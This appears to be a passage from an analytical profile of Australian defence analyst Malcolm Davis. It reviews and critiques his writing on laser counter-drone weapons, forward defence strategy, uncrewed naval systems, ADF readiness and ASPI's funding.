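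In April 2026 Davis returned to the subject with a short ASPI paper, *Light speed weapons*, which cites EOS's claim that its Apollo laser can disable more than 20 drones a minute and destroy targets up to three kilometres away. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a minute. If 100 such drones arrived together, one Apollo working at about the claimed rate would stop roughly 20 of them, so the defender would need about five lasers at each site under attack.

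The paper covers high-energy lasers, which burn or blind a target, and high-power microwave weapons, which disrupt its electronics. In it, Davis put the cost of a shot at between a few cents and a few dollars, compared with up to US$4 million for a Patriot missile. Iran's Shahed drones cost about $20,000 each, so a defender using a Patriot to shoot one down could spend 200 times as much as the attacker. He again gave no purchase price for a laser.

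In other ways the paper is more cautious than the 2025 report. Davis explained that lasers need a lot of power, must hold a beam steady on a moving target and cannot reach over the horizon. Rain, fog and smoke weaken the beam, which can also lose strength by heating the air in its path. He found no confirmed use of lasers or microwave weapons in the war with Iran as of late March 2026. He concluded that directed-energy weapons would complement missiles, which Australia would still need against longer-range ballistic and cruise missiles. Australia's A$1.3 billion counter-drone program was focused on weapons that physically destroy drones, such as guns and missiles. Davis wanted a national strategy for directed energy, with lasers on the navy's destroyers and joint development with AUKUS partners, Japan or South Korea.

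### Defending farther from home

ASPI names Davis as the sole author of *Projecting power forward*, published in November 2026. He argued that the ADF should be ready to meet an attacker farther away than the northern approaches, which the drone wall would guard, because Chinese weapons can strike Australia from increasing distances. Under this strategy, which he called "forward defence in depth", Australian forces would operate from forward locations as well as from northern Australia, with better sensors and more resilient command systems. They would work closely with the United States, Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. The strategy would depend heavily on whether those governments let Australia use their territory in a war with China. Indonesia, which has a long tradition of non-alignment, might well refuse.

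## Commentary, press interviews and public appearances

Davis argued for "forward defence in depth" in a short article in 2018, so the idea was not new in 2026. Most of his articles appear in The Strategist and are about a thousand words long.

Other sites repost his articles. Open Forum, an Australian discussion site, carried twelve between August 2023 and April 2026, on subjects from India's moon landing to laser weapons. It often changes the titles. Its *Hard power matters too* has the same text as The Strategist's *The importance of hard power for the ADF*, so a count by title would include that article twice. Baird Maritime, a shipping trade publication, ran nine of his pieces on naval matters between 2019 and April 2024, all but one labelled "opinion". The National Interest also has an author page for him.

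In his articles, Davis usually responds to something in the news and argues one point to ministers, officials and general readers, which leaves little room for costs or counter-arguments. The articles credit no reviewers, whereas in his 2025 report on autonomous systems he thanked seven people by name as well as external reviewers.

### Moving the front line north

Since the late 1980s, Australian planners have built the ADF around the "sea–air gap", the stretch of water and airspace that an attacker from the north would have to cross. In *'Forward defence in depth' for Australia* (2018), Davis argued that this made sense when the region was calmer and nobody in it could match Australian technology, but that neither was still true. He thought the ADF should therefore be able to fight well beyond the gap, in the South China Sea or deep in the South Pacific. He also wanted Australia to have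 its own anti-access weapons, the kind he had worried about China having in his Beijing paper.

Much of the article lists military capabilities Davis thought Australia should acquire. The air force had retired its long-range F-111 bombers in 2010, and he thought the F-35 fighter lacked the range and payload to fill the gap. He proposed flying from bases in other countries, such as Manus Island in Papua New Guinea, and arming the fighters with a cruise missile that would reach 1,800 kilometres. Destroyers and frigates would get Tomahawk missiles. To find targets that far away, Australia would add transmitters to its long-range radar network and buy more surveillance drones and satellites. Davis sharply criticised relying on the Attack-class submarines then on order, which he said were for "the war after next" because the first would not arrive until the mid-2030s.

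He expanded the idea into an ASPI paper in June 2019 and summarised the paper in *Taking Australia's defence strategy forward* (The Strategist, 2019). He now treated the sea–air gap as the ADF's "main rear area". Davis proposed a formal alliance with the United States and Japan, and a chain of bases from Okinawa through Guam and Micronesia to Manus Island and northern Australia, from which the three countries' submarines and aircraft would strike inside the first island chain. He also wanted Australia and Indonesia to open their bases to each other. The ADF would then have the best chance to "kill the archer before he releases his arrow". Davis denied that this was a "cult of the offensive". He wanted China to expect that a war would do it too much harm.

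Mike Scrafton, a former senior Defence official, criticised the paper in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian public-policy journal. He thought it unrealistic to expect Australian forces to knock out Chinese forces before the Chinese fired, since China was already preparing against the much stronger United States. He called some of the proposed deployments "blatantly aggressive acts" and doubted that Southeast Asian governments, with China's huge army nearby, would side with Australia in a war. He compared the strategy to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's pre-1914 plan for a quick victory over France, because he thought it left a government no option except major war.

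Scrafton was less fair in suggesting that Davis seemed to expect Australia might have to face China alone, since Davis's summary states explicitly that Australia "can't do it alone". But his objection about striking first is serious, because an archer who has not released an arrow has not yet attacked anyone. Destroying Chinese launchers after a war had begun would be ordinary military practice, but destroying them beforehand would mean Australia had started the war, and the summary does not make clear which Davis meant. Even the first reading carries a risk, because two forces within range of each other both have reason to act quickly in a crisis if each has much to gain by shooting first. This is the security dilemma from Davis's own academic work, but with much less time for decisions.

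### Robots at sea

By January 2024, Australia had cancelled the Attack-class submarines and planned to buy nuclear-powered ones through AUKUS. Davis still thought the navy was relying too heavily on submarines. In The Strategist's *Taking robots and AI to war at sea* (2024), which Baird Maritime reposted two weeks later, he pointed out that a navy needs about three submarines to keep one available, so a fleet of eight would provide two or three at any time. He wanted uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, some of them armed, to make up the shortfall, with small teams supervising many machines.

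Davis wrote that AI would sort the data from the machines' sensors and, in time, run the machines from day to day. People would be "strictly 'on the loop'". Yet he also wrote that human oversight remained essential for major decisions such as the use of lethal force. He did not say whether a person would have to approve each attack or only be able to stop it. He also wanted the whole force to decide and act faster than its opponent, which would leave less time to do either. The article is firmer on human oversight than his 2025 report, which also allowed for people who only start a system on its task.

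Davis also warned that a navy of 12 surface warships and eight submarines was too small. A few weeks later, the government published a plan for 26 surface ships. According to Open Forum's summary of his February 2024 article, Davis welcomed the plan but said that a shortage of sailors was as big a problem as a shortage of modern ships and missiles.

### Ready for which war?

In April 2025, The Strategist published Davis's *Australia's defence readiness*, a chapter of the ASPI report *Agenda for Change 2025* that Open Forum reposted as "Ready for action?". Davis argued that the ADF risked being stuck in a "no-man's-land", unable to fight now and not investing properly for a later war. The ADF had 57,346 full-time personnel and 32,049 reservists in July 2023, and efforts to recruit more seemed to be failing.

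By this time Australia was buying Tomahawks and other long-range missiles, much as Davis had urged in 2018. He now criticised the quantity of weapons rather than the kind. The missiles were coming from abroad in limited numbers, and the new Australian production line would start with short-range rockets. Davis expected that Australia would need at least a decade before it could make weapons suited to long-range deterrence. Northern bases also lacked missile defences, and the government had put off choosing interceptors until 2026. Davis argued that forces cannot "strike deep" if they cannot "see deep", and the ADF depended for satellites on the United States and on companies such as Starlink, which might cut off access.

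These are specific complaints, and the ones about stockpiles and base defences also answer part of Scrafton's criticism that Davis imagined a short war. The article is weaker on priorities. Davis called for more people, munitions, missile defences, drones and satellites, and warned that AUKUS could leave too little money for the rest of the ADF. The article gives a minister little help in choosing among these, because Davis's answer is a larger budget. The government planned to raise defence spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by the mid-2030s, which he considered too little. In 2018 he had doubted that 2 per cent would be enough.

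### Chinese bombers and American carriers

In September 2025, satellite pictures showed a large uncrewed Chinese aircraft shaped like the American B-2 bomber. In *China may soon reach far into the Pacific with many uncrewed bombers* (2025), published in The Strategist, Davis wrote that such an aircraft, armed with long-range missiles, could threaten bases and ships far from China, perhaps in a surprise attack at the start of a war over Taiwan. The United States and its allies might then be unable to get close enough to help the island. He wanted them to build long-range, fighter-like drones cheap enough to buy in quantity.

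There was little evidence for "many" bombers. A photograph can show an aircraft's shape and rough size, but not its mission, its price or how many China will order, and Davis acknowledged that its role as a bomber was speculation. He reasoned that China could afford a large fleet because uncrewed aircraft usually cost less to operate. That is true of simple drones, but a stealthy aircraft of this size would still need expensive engines, materials and sensors, so leaving out the crew would save only part of the cost.

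Davis returned to forward defence in March 2026, prompted by the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. In *The importance of hard power for the ADF*, published in The Strategist, he noted that American carrier groups were hitting Iranian targets while staying out of Iran's reach. He thought Australia was unlikely to buy carriers, but said its warships and submarines could apply the same principle with long-range missiles. He cited two Chinese naval deployments in 2025 as a sign that distance no longer protected Australia. He argued that the sea–air gap was once more a rear area and that the ADF should again "shoot the archer before he releases his arrow".

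Iran is a poor guide to a war with China because it could not reach the American carriers, which could attack from safety. China has built its missiles to keep American ships at a distance, as Davis had explained in his Beijing paper, and six months earlier he had warned that the allies might not get near Taiwan. He granted that the geography was different and that Australia could not match the scale of the American effort, but he did not explain how Australian ships would survive where American ones might not.

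His view of submarines had also softened. In 2018 he said that waiting at least 13 years for the first new boat was "not an adequate response". In 2026 he judged that the navy was "heading in the right direction", though the first nuclear-powered submarine was still about seven years away, based on the 2033 date he had given earlier. The shorter wait partly explains the change, as does the planned purchase of 11 Japanese-designed frigates, which would strengthen the surface fleet in the meantime.

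### ASPI's funding and the question of bias

Scrafton opens the article with a complaint about ASPI's "relentless push for ever greater defence spending". Other critics argue that the institute's funding shapes its work. ASPI has taken money from Australia's Department of Defence, from foreign governments including the United States, and from companies that sell weapons. Bob Carr, a former Australian foreign minister, has accused it of a one-sided, pro-American view. These charges are against the institute. Scrafton did criticise Davis by name, but made no claim about who had paid for the paper.

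ASPI routinely responds in its publications that it discloses its funders and remains independent in its research and editorial judgements. Readers can use these disclosures to look for conflicts of interest, although disclosure cannot prove that there are none.

Some evidence counts against a simple link between money and Davis's opinions. He was already calling for much higher defence spending in his 2013 article on China's air defence zone, more than two years before ASPI hired him. He has also repeatedly criticised the Department of Defence, and his case for cheap drones goes against the interests of companies that sell expensive ones. But higher budgets and more missiles would benefit the arms industry as a whole, and a think tank can acquire a slant without pressuring anyone, by hiring people who already agree with it. The two space reports that governments helped pay for involve more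 direct conflicts of interest.

### Interviews, conferences and parliament

In interviews, Davis has mostly discussed the subjects he writes about. On the Cyber Security Weekly Podcast in March 2019, he talked about hypersonic weapons, AI-controlled swarms and "slaughterbots", a name from a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt and kill people. His 2025 report, by contrast, treats swarms mainly as something Australia should acquire.

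In *Shaping a Way Ahead for Australian Defence* (Laird, 2023), the American defence analyst Robbin Laird reports an October 2023 interview with Davis about defence policy and Australia's need for its own space capabilities. Laird calls Davis a colleague and describes concern in Australian defence circles that the government had not followed through on its own hard-hitting defence review. The interview was friendly, so it shows little about how Davis answers someone who disagrees with him.

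Davis (2025) wrote about the first of China's 2025 naval deployments in *China's Naval Projection Sends Important Signals Across the Indo Pacific*, published by the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank. He called the deployment a "shot across the bow" of the Australian government's "rather relaxed approach to defence spending" and wrote that the ships had "partly circumnavigated" Australia. His articles of April 2025 and March 2026 omit the word "partly".

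In February 2026 he joined a podcast from the trade outlet Defence Connect to discuss the new American National Defense Strategy. Tongol, in *CONTESTED GROUND*, gives the themes as deterrence by denial and the limits of depending on an ally. The second theme is difficult for Davis, whose forward strategy relies on American forces even as he argues for more self-reliance. The news and opinion site Independent Australia cites him as wanting the government to clarify whether the United States remains genuinely committed to AUKUS. In his article on Iran, he expressed no such doubt and treated the submarines as on their way.

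ASPI listed Davis as a speaker at its 2026 Defence Conference but did not name a session. The Department of Defence's *ASPI Defence Conference, Q&A* (2026) records another part of the event, where Mike Hughes, the head of Davis's program, hosted the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, on 25 June.

There is no confirmed case of Davis giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary committee report, cites ASPI's suggestion that AI could take over "mundane tasks" and free people for work that needs a human for ethical or operational reasons. Davis had made a similar argument about the navy in 2024, but the committee attributed the suggestion to ASPI, and a colleague may well have written ASPI's submission.
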